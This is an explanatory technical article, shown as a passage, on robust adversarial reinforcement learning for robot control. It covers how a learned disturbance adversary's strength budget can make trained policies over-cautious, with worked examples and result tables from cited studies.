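# Over-cautious control policies from worst-case training, and how to limit the adversary's strength

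## Training a controller against a learned adversary

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Engineers use it to produce control policies, the rules that determine how a robot leg, car or aircraft acts from moment to moment. They mostly train these policies in simulation, because practice on real machines is slow, costly and sometimes dangerous. But no simulator matches the real machine exactly, and a policy that makes a robot walk well in simulation may let it fall on a real floor with slightly less friction.

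One remedy is to train the policy together with an adversary, a second learned program that disturbs it during training. The resulting policy often copes better with conditions it never trained in. It can also be too cautious, moving slowly or hardly at all, because it was trained against disturbances far worse than any it will meet. The adversary therefore needs to be strong enough to make the policy robust, but not so strong that the policy becomes over-cautious.

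### States, actions and returns

Hopper is a standard test task in which a simulated one-legged robot moves in a vertical plane. The robot has four rigid links (torso, upper leg, lower leg and foot) and three motorised joints. Its *state* is 11 numbers that describe joint angles and velocities. An *action* is a set of commands to the three joints. After each action, a physics simulator computes the next state, and the controller receives a *reward*, mostly for moving forward and staying upright.

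A *policy*, written π, maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize expected return.

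That expectation depends on the dynamics, the probabilities with which each state and action lead to each next state. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than sixty test tasks for robust policies, uses "nominal" for the environment that the designer originally expected the policy to face. The *nominal dynamics* are thus those of the simulator without interference, and the *nominal return* is a policy's average return there.

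### The game between two policies

Now let a second policy, ν, act in the same simulation. At each step both policies see the state. The first chooses an action a, the second chooses a disturbance w, and the next state depends on both. If the first earns a reward r, the second earns −r. Game theorists call this a two-player zero-sum Markov game. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, call the first player the *protagonist* and the second the *adversary*. Writing J(π, ν) for the protagonist's expected return when the two meet, the goal of training is

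max over π of ( min over ν of J(π, ν) ).

For each protagonist policy, the inner minimization finds the adversary that brings its return lowest, and the outer maximization then chooses the protagonist policy whose lowest return is highest. At a solution, neither player can do better by changing its own policy alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* that such an equilibrium always exists when the states and actions are finite in number. But Hopper's states and actions are continuous, and the exact methods that Pinto and colleagues considered take time exponential in the number of available actions. In practice, people therefore train towards the equilibrium without computing it.

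Reinforcement learning took the idea of such a game from robust control, the part of control engineering that deals with controllers whose model of the machine is wrong. Morimoto and Doya's *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (journal version 2005) starts from the point that a modelling error has the same effect as a disturbance. If a real pendulum is heavier than the modelled one, it moves as the modelled one would if something were pushing on it. H-infinity control theory bounds how much the system can amplify any disturbance into error, and finding a controller that meets the bound amounts to playing against the worst disturbance.

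Morimoto and Doya trained an "actor" to control the system and a "disturber" to disturb it. They penalized the disturber by the squared size of its push, multiplied by the square of the bound. A tighter bound therefore reduced this penalty and made the disturber stronger, and if the bound was too tight, the equations had no solution. They tested the method on swinging a pendulum upright, training with a mass of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01. The robust controller still succeeded at 3 kg and 0.3, where an ordinary one failed, but the ordinary controller needed fewer swings on the original pendulum.

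### The RARL algorithm

Pinto and colleagues applied this game to neural-network policies and larger simulated robots, and called the method robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL). They argued that nobody can list every way a simulator might differ from the world, but that many differences act like extra forces. For instance, high friction on a real floor resembles a force at the foot against the direction of motion. A policy that withstands such forces should also withstand changes in friction or mass.

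The adversary does not need to have the same controls as the protagonist. In Hopper, the protagonist commands three joints while the adversary applies a two-dimensional force to the foot. In HalfCheetah, a planar two-legged runner with a 17-number state and six motorised joints, the adversary applies a two-dimensional force to the torso and to each foot, for six numbers in total. Pinto and colleagues chose these points using their knowledge of where each robot is weak. They also noted that an adversary in a simulator can do things no protagonist can, such as suddenly change the friction.

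Training then runs as follows.

1. Give both policies random starting parameters.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run a batch of episodes in which both players act, and use the protagonist's states, actions and rewards to update it towards a higher return. Do this a set number of times.
3. Freeze the protagonist. Run fresh episodes and update the adversary in the same way, with the sign of the reward reversed.
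4. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

The updates used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far one update can move a policy. Both players were small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, and training took 500 rounds each for Hopper and HalfCheetah. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) still alternates between training the two players but uses a newer update method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

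Step 3 matters because a protagonist trained against a fixed adversary can learn to handle only that adversary's behavior. An adversary that keeps learning is trained to find new weaknesses as the protagonist corrects old ones. In the Hopper task, the adversary learned to push horizontally against the robot's motion while the robot was in the air. Once the foot touched the ground, the adversary pushed to counteract gravity and reduce friction. In a pole-balancing task, when the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel. The cart then had to go even faster to stay under the pole, whereas a push the other way would only have required it to slow down.

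Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starts, all at standard mass and friction, then tested them at other combinations of the two. At most combinations, the RARL policies for Hopper and HalfCheetah earned clearly more reward than ordinarily trained policies, and their average scores without any disturbance were no lower. This is good evidence that training against an adversary's forces can prepare a policy for some modelling errors, at least in simulation, where both the training and the tests took place.

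Training the protagonist and adversary in alternation is not guaranteed to find a good solution. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, trace this method to fictitious play, a game-theory heuristic that often works but is not certain to converge. They also cite findings that RARL can be unstable even on linear systems with quadratic costs, which are among the simplest problems in control. According to Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, the adversary can also converge faster than the protagonist and produce overly aggressive disturbances. A RARL policy may therefore perform poorly for at least two reasons. The adversary may have been allowed too much force, so that even a perfect solution of the game would be over-cautious, or the force limit may have been reasonable but the training failed to find a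 good solution.

### The force limit as the main setting

Pinto and colleagues explain the role of the adversary's force in terms of percentiles. When a policy could face many versions of the dynamics, ordinary training on a mixture of them maximises the average return. A more careful designer might maximise the average over only the worst tenth of cases, which is a form of conditional value at risk. Those cases are hard to sample directly, so RARL trains an adversary to find them. The designer sets the adversary's maximum force instead of a percentile. With zero force, RARL is ordinary reinforcement learning, and as the force grows, training optimises for lower percentiles. Very large forces bias the sampling and make learning unstable. At the extreme, Pinto and colleagues write, "an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the protagonist from achieving the task".

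It helps to put this in symbols. Call the largest permitted force the *strength budget*, ε, and call all the disturbances within it the *uncertainty set*. The *worst-case return* of a policy π is

V(π, ε) = min of J(π, ν) over all adversaries ν whose disturbances satisfy ‖w‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖w‖ is the size of the push. V(π, 0) is the nominal return. A stronger adversary can always choose to push gently, so for every policy V(π, ε) either falls or stays level as ε rises.

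As ε grows, the worst-case return falls faster for some policies than for others. A fast gait may have the highest nominal return but collapse under a modest shove, while a slow shuffle starts lower and loses little. Training at a given ε aims to find the policy with the highest worst-case return at that ε, so the choice of ε determines which gait is favored. If the robot will only meet shoves that the fast gait can withstand, but the designer trains for stronger ones, training can favor the shuffle, and the robot gives up speed for protection it never needs. *Over-conservatism* in this sense means giving up more nominal return than the disturbances expected in use would justify. If ε is large enough, every policy fails, and the worst-case return no longer distinguishes between them.

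Force corresponds only loosely to percentile. Pinto and colleagues give no formula for converting one into the other, and a general one seems unlikely to exist, since a push that a heavy walker absorbs may topple a light hopper. The force limit therefore doesn't directly show how pessimistic the training has become. Removing the limit doesn't solve the problem either. Lee and Lee observe that an adversary with no penalty or other restraint can make the protagonist's cost arbitrarily high by increasing the disturbance.

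### Disturbing the machine and disturbing its sensors

The adversaries discussed so far act on the machine. Much of the literature instead studies adversaries that falsify what the policy observes. The two problems are easy to confuse because work on both uses the terms "adversary", "budget" and "worst case".

The survey by Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, distinguishes disturbances that change the true state from those that change only what the policy observes. A push on Hopper's foot changes the next state whatever the policy does, and so affects the rest of the episode. A false reading of the knee angle has an effect only if the policy acts differently because of it. Disturbances to actions belong in the first group, since a motor that delivers something other than the command also changes the next state.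 Researchers sometimes use them as a substitute for errors in the dynamics, according to *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization* (2021), although such errors need not originate in the actions. Lee and Lee similarly argue that an adversary that can only alter the protagonist's actions has bounded influence by construction, but represents unreliable motors better than a lasting change in the dynamics.

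Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard formulation of the sensor problem in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. When the true state is s, the adversary shows the policy another state from a permitted set B(s), usually the neighbours of s. The policy acts on what it sees, but the environment moves on from s itself. In their example, a car plans its route from a slightly wrong satellite position and drives into a wall. The budget ε here limits the error in a reading, so it is a different quantity from an ε in newtons. Training can still look very much like RARL. For example, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) also alternates between training a policy and training an adversary.

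In a three-state example, Zhang and colleagues show that the best ordinary policy gets no reward once the adversary swaps the readings, while a policy that acts at random still gets some. They also prove that sometimes no policy based only on the current observation is best from every starting state, because doing better from one start means doing worse from another. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* that this can happen even when policies use the whole history of observations. However, with finitely many states and actions, an equilibrium does exist once the distribution of starting states is fixed.

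In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) trained four kinds of policy to balance a pole on a cart: two by ordinary methods, one by RARL, and one by RAP, a variant of RARL with a population of adversaries. They then disturbed the dynamics (by tapping the top of the pole), the actions and the observations separately, and found that the ranking of the policies depended on which was disturbed. Under random noise, RAP did best against noise in the actions, while PPO, one of the ordinary methods, did best against strong noise in the observations. Neither adversarial method was clearly better than PPO against noise in the dynamics.

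PPO and RAP were also trained with added noise. More noise in the dynamics gradually lowered the later scores, and noise in the actions did little harm except at certain high levels, but noise in the observations brought the scores down to nearly zero as soon as it was introduced. These results do not measure the effect of a learned adversary, because the noise was random and the main task was simple. Still, they make it risky to assume that a tolerable adversary budget or a rate of performance loss found in an experiment on sensors also applies to forces.

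## Why a strong adversary makes a policy timid or makes it give up

A robot trained against a strong adversary may barely move, for several possible reasons. Staying still may be the best response to an adversary that strong. The adversary may have made every action equally bad, which leaves the robot nothing to learn from. Or each disturbance may be modest on its own but ruinous when the adversary can repeat it at every step.

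### A bridge, a detour and staying put

An agent on one side of a ravine has three choices. The bridge has three exposed steps and gives a reward of 10 on arrival. The detour has one exposed step and gives a reward of 6. Staying put gives 0. A fall ends the episode with a reward of −10. Rewards are not discounted. Under the nominal dynamics the agent never falls, so the returns are 10, 6 and 0.

The adversary can raise the chance of falling at each exposed step from zero to at most ε. This ε is a probability instead of a force, but it serves as the strength budget in the same way. Since a fall always pays less than an arrival, the adversary does most harm by using the whole budget at every exposed step. The agent then survives all three steps of the bridge with probability (1 − ε)³, and the bridge's worst-case return is

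10(1 − ε)³ − 10[1 − (1 − ε)³] = 20(1 − ε)³ − 10.

The detour has a single exposed step, so its worst-case return is

6(1 − ε) − 10ε = 6 − 16ε.

The two are equal when (1 − ε)² = 0.8, which gives ε ≈ 0.1056. Above that value the detour is better, until its worst-case return reaches zero at ε = 6/16 = 0.375. Beyond 0.375, the best choice is to stay put.

| ε | Bridge, worst case | Detour, worst case | Staying put | Best choice | Nominal return of that choice |
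|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 | bridge | 10 |
| 0.05 | 7.15 | 5.20 | 0 | bridge | 10 |
| 0.10 | 4.58 | 4.40 | 0 | bridge | 10 |
| 0.15 | 2.28 | 3.60 | 0 | detour | 6 |
| 0.25 | −1.56 | 2.00 | 0 | detour | 6 |
| 0.40 | −5.68 | −0.40 | 0 | stay put | 0 |

As ε rises, the nominal return of the best choice drops from 10 to 6 and then to 0, with nothing in between. The best worst-case return has no such jumps. It declines smoothly, passing about 4.3 at the first switch and reaching 0 at the second. A designer who watches only the return earned against the adversary will therefore see nothing unusual at the budget where the policy abandons the bridge. (A real robot can choose from a continuous range of gaits, so it may slow down gradually.)

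### Caution that is optimal for the game

After the first switch the agent still crosses the ravine, but its nominal return is 4 lower. After the second it gives up, meaning it no longer attempts the task, and its return is 0 whether ε is 0.4 or 0.9. It also never takes an exposed step, so more training against the adversary gives it no practice at crossing.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar distinction using the example of a narrow bridge. A robust policy should avoid the bridge if doing so loses little reward. If the agent has to cross, the disturbances must stay weak enough that crossing is still possible.

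The policy that stays put at ε = 0.4 solves the max-min problem exactly, because its worst-case return is 0, against −0.40 for the detour and −5.68 for the bridge. A better optimiser or a longer training run would only find this policy more reliably. The fault lies in the specification, because the designer allowed a 40% chance of falling at every exposed step and then trained the policy to maximise its worst-case return. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) also traces excessive caution to the max-min objective itself.

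Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, give an example in which one impossible option is enough to make the protagonist give up. An adversary hides a bowl in one of three cabinets. The left one is easy to reach, the middle one is harder, and the right one is locked. The protagonist can't see where the bowl is, must decide whether to try to grab it, and is penalized for a failed attempt. In use, the bowl will always be in a cabinet that opens, so the protagonist should always try. But the adversary may choose the locked cabinet during training, and in every Nash equilibrium the protagonist never tries.

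Designers can easily give the adversary a way to make the task impossible without meaning to. Lanier and colleagues describe a warehouse robot whose simulator can place items out of reach or permanently block an important hallway with traffic. They argue that an adversary that can set an impossible task will learn to do so. If the adversary can only push on a balanced pole, a designer can lower the force limit by hand until the task becomes possible again. This may be impractical when the adversary controls layouts, events and dozens of physical coefficients.

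### When every action earns the same

In the route example, staying put is always safe, so the three returns differ and a learner can find out which is highest. If the adversary could also knock the agent off the ledge where it waits, all three choices would return −10 at ε = 1. Schott and colleagues describe the general case, where an adversary can destroy the reward signal completely and every action in every state therefore has the same minimum worst-case value.

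Reinforcement learning mostly works by making an action more likely when it leads to a higher return than the policy usually gets from that state. When every action leads to the same return, the difference is zero, and training does not make a careful crossing more likely than a careless one.

Designers often penalize a controller for effort, to discourage jerky or wasteful movement. If an adversary makes the rest of the reward the same for every action, these small penalties determine what the policy does. In the simulated driving task in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019), the penalty per step is 0.1 for full acceleration and 0.2 for full steering, so the best policy against such an adversary would be to do nothing. If the policy also loses reward as time passes, its best option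 may be to end the episode. In Lanier and colleagues' Lava World, the protagonist jumps into lava at once because the adversary has made any search for the goal hopeless.

Learning can stall even when the returns aren't exactly equal. At ε = 0.9, an agent that tries to cross the bridge succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, so almost all it experiences is falling. An agent early in training can also fall on almost every attempt at a much lower ε, since it falls often even when nothing disturbs it.

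The adversary also learns less from its rewards. Ma and colleagues point out that while the protagonist is weak, disturbances of different sizes earn the adversary similar rewards. The adversary therefore has no incentive to choose a milder disturbance, even if the protagonist could learn from it. The game may still have a good solution, in which a skilled protagonist withstands the full budget, but the protagonist never gets the practice it needs to learn that solution.

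### Harm that compounds from step to step

At ε = 0.1, the chance of falling is 10% with one exposed step and 27% with three. If a route has n exposed steps and the reward is 10 for arriving and −10 for falling, its worst-case return reaches zero when (1 − ε)ⁿ = ½. That happens at ε = 0.5 for one step, 0.206 for three, 0.067 for ten and 0.007 for a hundred. The driving episodes of Ma and colleagues last up to 200 steps. An ε that looks mild for a single step can therefore be prohibitive over a whole episode.

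The route example probably understates the effect for a walking robot because it treats the risk at each exposed step as independent. A shove can leave a robot off balance, and the next shove can arrive before it has recovered. Schott and colleagues warn that disturbances chosen to be worst at each step may drive an agent into states it cannot recover from. They describe such adversaries, including the one in RARL, as potentially "excessively pessimistic".

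An adversary that chooses afresh at every step can also produce conditions that no real environment would. Theorists call an uncertainty set *sa-rectangular* if the adversary may pick the worst dynamics separately for each state s and action a. The assumption is popular because it makes the worst case easy to compute. An algorithm called robust value iteration can handle one state and action at a time, by repeating the update

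Q(s, a) ← min over P in B(s, a) of E[ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ],

where Q(s, a) is the estimated worst-case return after taking action a in state s, B(s, a) is the set of dynamics allowed there, and the expectation is over next states s′ drawn from P.

*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) notes that worst-case training produces very conservative policies because the environment's properties may change drastically from one time step to the next. For example, a floor could be icy whenever the robot's foot pushes off and sticky whenever the foot swings forward, whereas real floors don't change in time with the robot's gait.

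In the route example, the agent preferred the detour only because the adversary could strike again at each step. Suppose instead that the danger comes from the weather. On a fraction ε of days a storm makes every exposed step fatal, and on all other days every step is safe. The bridge is then worth 10 − 20ε and the detour is still worth 6 − 16ε, so the bridge is better at every ε below 1 and worth crossing up to ε = 0.5. Some methods therefore limit how often the adversary may strike or how fast it may change the disturbance.

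### Training that never reached the solution

A policy can also perform badly because the training failed to solve a reasonable game. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate this on a system so simple that they can calculate the right answer. Its state is a single number x, which changes at each step according to

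x′ = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w,

where u is the protagonist's action and w the adversary's. Each player's policy is one number, K or L, with u = −Kx and w = −Lx. Each step therefore multiplies the state by 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L. If this factor lies between −1 and 1 the state shrinks towards zero, and otherwise it doesn't settle.

The game has an equilibrium at K ≈ −5.50 and L ≈ 0.88, where the factor is about 0.36 and the system is comfortably stable. Zhang and colleagues started the protagonist at K = −4.6, which also stabilises the system as long as the adversary does nothing (the factor is 0.63). They then held K fixed and let the adversary improve, as RARL does in its alternating scheme. The adversary's updates made the system unstable, even with exact gradients and very small steps, because the adversary had no best reply to that K to converge to.

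They also proved that training reaches the equilibrium under two conditions. The protagonist must start from a controller that already withstands the worst-case adversary, and it must take small steps, with the adversary fully solving its own problem before each one. The rules of the game and the adversary's powers are the same whether training succeeds or fails, so the specification can't have caused the failure.

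Timidity is easy to tell from instability in a linear system, but it is harder to tell from other failures in a neural network policy, because they all show up as a low return. Ma and colleagues trained a simulated car to keep or change lanes while an adversary altered its acceleration and steering by up to 20% of their maximum values. In the zero-sum version of the game, some protagonists became too conservative, some never recovered from early failures and kept performing poorly, and others overfitted to an adversary that always pushed as hard as it could.

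Across all their tests, Ma and colleagues found that most of the adversarially trained policies did worse than an ordinary policy on both driving efficiency and safety. This suggests that the training failed, because a policy that is optimally cautious for the game should gain some safety in return for the efficiency it loses. They suspect that the adversary became too strong for the protagonist to recover from at its current level of skill, so training settled on a poor equilibrium. The evidence is not conclusive, because some of the tests changed the car's steering response or axle distance, and even a perfect solution to the training game isn't guaranteed to handle such changes.

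In *ARC* (2021), the protagonist drives behind a car that the adversary controls. Under strict competition, the protagonist either became overly conservative or overfitted to the adversary's car and lost the ability to drive in ordinary traffic. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that when a system is hard to stabilise, it is easier to learn a powerful adversary than a stable controller. Too strong an adversary can then make the policy less robust, so a timid policy is not necessarily safe.

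Comparing a trained policy with staying put can sometimes show that training failed to find the game's solution. In the route example, staying put earns 0 against any adversary. If a trained policy earns −3 against some permitted adversary, its worst-case return is −3 or lower, so it can't be the solution. A policy that beats staying put may still be far from the solution. If the policy improves when the adversary's budget is lowered, that is weaker evidence of failed training, because a weaker adversary can also help when the game is badly specified.

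### Over-conservative compared with what?

Nobody can tell from a policy's behavior alone whether it is over-conservative. Suppose the chance of falling at each exposed step is q in actual use. The three choices then have the following average returns.

| Chance of falling in use, q | Bridge | Detour | Staying put |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8.82 | 5.68 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.24 | 2.80 | 0 |
| 0.40 | −5.68 | −0.40 | 0 |

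A policy that takes the detour is over-conservative at q = 0.02, where it gives up 3.14 for protection it doesn't need, but it is the best policy available at q = 0.20. Staying put gives up 8.82 in the first case and nothing in the third. Lanier and colleagues suggest that a designer probably doesn't need to prepare for tasks harder than those expected in use. They also warn that too narrow an uncertainty set leaves the agent vulnerable to conditions it will meet. For example, an agent trained at ε = 0.05 takes the bridge, and at q = 0.20 it earns 0.24 when the detour would have earned 2.80.

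Setting ε to the largest disturbance expected in use can still be far too pessimistic. Suppose that one time in twenty, independently of the other steps, an exposed step has a 40% chance of causing a fall, and that it is otherwise safe. The average chance of a fall is 2% per exposed step, so the bridge is worth 8.82. Setting ε to the largest value, 0.40, nevertheless produces a policy that stays put, because the adversary applies the largest disturbance at every exposed step, although in use it occurs rarely and at random.

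Lanier and colleagues point out that good average performance can be unacceptable where safety or regulation requires an agent to cope with rare conditions. Part of that concern belongs in the reward. If the true penalty for a fall is 100 instead of 10, then at q = 0.02 the detour is worth 3.88 and the bridge only 3.53, so the seemingly timid choice is right. The designer should then correct the penalty in the reward. An over-strong adversary might produce the same detour, but with a slightly larger budget it would produce an agent that stays put.

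## What robustness costs in nominal return

In the route example, an agent trained at ε = 0.15 takes the detour and gives up 4 of the 10 points it could earn when nothing disturbs it. An agent trained against a weaker adversary, at ε = 0.05, takes the bridge and earns all 10. Worst-case training therefore doesn't always lower nominal return. It does when the adversary is strong enough to change which policy is best, and it can when the training works badly.

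### A ceiling and a floor on nominal return

Write V\*(ε) for the highest worst-case return that any policy can reach at budget ε, and π_ε for a policy that reaches it. V\*(0) is then the highest possible nominal return, and

V\*(ε) ≤ V(π_ε, 0) ≤ V\*(0).

The right-hand inequality holds because V\*(0) is the maximum over all policies, including those trained against an adversary. The left-hand one holds because removing the adversary can't lower a policy's return. At ε = 0.15 in the route example, the three values are 3.60, 6 and 10. The nominal return lost to robustness, V\*(0) − V(π_ε, 0), is at least 0 and at most V\*(0) − V\*(ε), which is 6.40 here.

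When a robust policy scores higher than an ordinary one in the undisturbed simulator, the robust objective can't explain the gain by itself, because perfect ordinary training would have done at least as well if both methods could choose from the same policies. The adversary may have made the optimisation easier or led the protagonist to explore more, or the result may be due to chance.

### RARL's scores without an adversary

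Pinto and colleagues reported a gain of this kind. For each task, the table gives the average reward and standard deviation of the best of the 50 policies each method produced, tested without disturbance. The ordinary policies were trained with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the same update method RARL used. Swimmer is a three-link swimming robot and Walker2d is a two-legged walker.

| Task | Ordinary (TRPO) | RARL | Difference |
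|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 | +6.9% |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 | −1.1% |
| Hopper | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 | −0.7% |
| Walker2d | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 | +8.0% |

RARL had the better average over all 50 policies on every task except the pendulum, which both methods solved easily. Its runs also varied much less on Hopper.

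Because of the ceiling, the HalfCheetah and Walker2d results show that even the best ordinary runs stopped well short of the optimum. Pinto and colleagues note that only a small fraction of ordinary runs on Walker2d produce a stable walk. An adversary that keeps pushing the robot off balance may give it practice in states it would otherwise rarely visit. The Hopper scores fit this explanation. RARL's average was higher there but its best policy scored no better, so it seems to have made bad runs rarer.

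However, the experiment doesn't establish that cause. A control group trained with random pushes of the same size would help separate the effect of a learned adversary from the effect of any disturbance. The two methods also trained for equal numbers of rounds, but they may have used different amounts of data, because a RARL round can include several protagonist updates. The best score out of 50 runs also depends partly on luck.

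These results therefore don't show that robustness comes without a loss of nominal return. If the ordinary policy is poorly optimised, a robust policy can match its return and still be far below V\*(0).

### The trade-off as a curve

Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2006), treat nominal return and worst-case return as two goals and look for every efficient compromise between them. A policy is efficient in their sense if no other policy has the same worst-case return and a higher nominal return. They prove that every efficient policy maximises

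k · (nominal return) + (1 − k) · (worst-case return)

for some weight k between 0 and 1. Conversely, any policy that maximises this sum for a k strictly between 0 and 1 is efficient. Ordinary training corresponds to k = 1 and pure worst-case training to k = 0.

At ε = 0.40 in the route example, pure worst-case training chooses to stay put. If nominal return has weight k and worst-case return has weight 1 − k, the detour, with a worst-case return of −0.40, has a higher weighted sum than staying put once k exceeds 1/16, because 6k is then greater than 0.40(1 − k). The bridge, with a worst-case return of −5.68, has the highest weighted sum once k exceeds about 0.57. An agent that gives even a tenth of the weight to nominal return will therefore cross the ravine, although the adversary is as strong as before.

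The example also shows that giving up nominal return can improve the worst case by very different amounts. Moving from the bridge to the detour gives up 4 points of nominal return and improves the worst case by 5.28. Moving from the detour to staying put gives up another 6 points and improves the worst case by only 0.40.

Xu and Mannor give an algorithm that finds efficient policies for all values of k in one pass, so the designer can see the whole curve before choosing a point on it. It requires a finite number of states and actions, known transition probabilities, and uncertainty only in the rewards. The rewards in each state must lie in a set bounded by linear inequalities, and the adversary must be able to choose them independently for each state. The problem then becomes a parametric linear programme, which is a linear optimisation problem solved for every value of one parameter. In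 theory the computing time can grow exponentially, but the method usually works well in practice.

Under these assumptions, a policy determines how often the agent takes each action in each state, and with known transitions, the nominal return is a linear function of those frequencies. The worst-case return is the lowest of many such linear functions. Averaging the frequencies of two policies therefore gives the average of their nominal returns and at least the average of their worst-case returns. So as we move along the curve from the nominal optimum, each further unit of worst-case return requires giving up at least as much nominal return as the one before, as in the route example.

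In one numerical example, a machine costs more to run as it wears out. The operator can replace it at a known cost or keep running it at a cost known only to lie within an interval. The policy that minimizes nominal cost has a nominal cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28. The policy that minimizes worst-case cost has a nominal cost of 18.76 and a worst-case cost of 25.68. Full protection against the worst case thus raises the nominal cost and lowers the worst-case cost by about 12% each.

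An adversary that pushes a robot changes the transitions, and for that case Xu and Mannor give a counterexample rather than an algorithm. An agent moves to state A or state B with equal probability. From A, the nominal dynamics lead to a reward of 10, but the worst-case dynamics lead to state C. From B, the agent always reaches C. In C, it can choose a guaranteed reward of 5 or a gamble that yields 8 under the nominal dynamics and 4 in the worst case.

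Suppose nominal and worst-case returns count equally. An agent that came through A reaches C only in the worst case, so it should take the certain 5 over the gamble's worst-case return of 4. An agent that came through B should gamble, because the gamble's nominal and worst-case returns total 8 + 4, which is more than 5 + 5. The best action in C therefore depends on how the agent got there. A policy that depends only on the current state can't make that distinction, and the number of possible histories grows so quickly that the problem is intractable in general.

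The counterexample concerns the weighted sum. Robust value iteration still works when the worst case is the only goal and the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, later proposed a different compromise, in which the adversary chooses a probability distribution over the uncertain parameters, consistent with what the designer already knows about them. They show that this problem reduces to an ordinary worst-case problem, which is solvable in polynomial time under mild conditions.

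### Fixed budgets on Hopper

Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, trained Hopper policies at several fixed values of the budget ε, which limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ) between the adversary's next-state probabilities and the nominal ones. They tested the policies with randomly replaced actions, noisy observations and altered physics. Policies trained with small budgets failed under these disturbances, while those trained with large budgets were over-conservative and performed poorly. They use this result to argue for raising ε gradually during training.

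On Hopper, ordinary PPO outscored a policy trained with a large fixed adversary budget in all fifteen combinations of disturbance and strength, with five random starts for each method. In the mildest physics test, which rescaled each physical parameter by up to 10%, PPO scored 1,083 and the large-budget policy 529. The scores were 416 and 267 when the rescaling went up to 50%, and 790 and 353 when a random action replaced one command in ten.

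The large-budget Hopper policies gave up nominal return and did worse even under strong disturbances, whereas an efficient policy should have gained some protection. This may be partly because the test disturbances were random, while training prepared the policies for the worst case. But training also seems to have failed in some runs. The 95% confidence interval around the score of 353 was ±329, so the five policies must have differed greatly.

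On HalfCheetah, the large budget gave slightly higher scores than PPO in the physics tests, with 1,517 against 1,468 at 10% and 478 against 386 at 50%. The confidence intervals are wider than these differences, so the evidence of a benefit is weak. The experiment supports the claim that a large fixed budget can ruin a policy. It doesn't measure exactly how much nominal return the policy loses, because Satheesh and colleagues give no undisturbed scores in this comparison and the 10% physics test is only a rough substitute.

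### Whether optimality and robustness conflict

Li, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* that optimality and robustness need not conflict in principle, and that the loss in nominal return comes largely from how policies are trained. They study adversaries that falsify observations. They build on a result they credit to Li and others (2024), which assumes that the adversary may show the policy a false state only if it has the same best action as the true state.

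Under that assumption, an optimal policy chooses the right action whichever state it sees, so it loses nothing under attack and is also the optimal robust policy. The assumption excludes Zhang, Chen and colleagues' example of swapped readings, because the swapped states required different actions.

Li and colleagues then ask why adversarial training still produces low nominal returns. Policy-gradient methods improve a policy in small steps and stop when no small step helps, even if a better policy exists elsewhere. The strongest adversary greatly lowers the return of any policy that is easy to disturb, but hardly affects one that is robust and mediocre. To get from a mediocre robust policy to a good one, training may have to pass through fragile policies that score worse against the adversary, so it can stop at the mediocre one. In a problem with two states and two actions, about a third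 of the starting policies ended at a poor solution for this reason.

Four ways of training were tested on simulated robots, including the four-legged Ant. Each cell of the table gives the undisturbed return, followed by the lowest return under six kinds of attack.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3081 / 79 | 4662 / 336 | 5048 / −213 | 5381 / −3107 |
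| Strongest adversary | 2101 / 1001 | 2095 / 1270 | 1412 / 1079 | 1709 / 1648 |
| Strongest adversary plus ordinary objective | 3699 / 1130 | 4206 / 2496 | 4997 / 1086 | 5390 / 1185 |
| Milder adversary plus ordinary objective | 3684 / 1340 | 4732 / 2699 | 4837 / 3181 | 5024 / 2825 |

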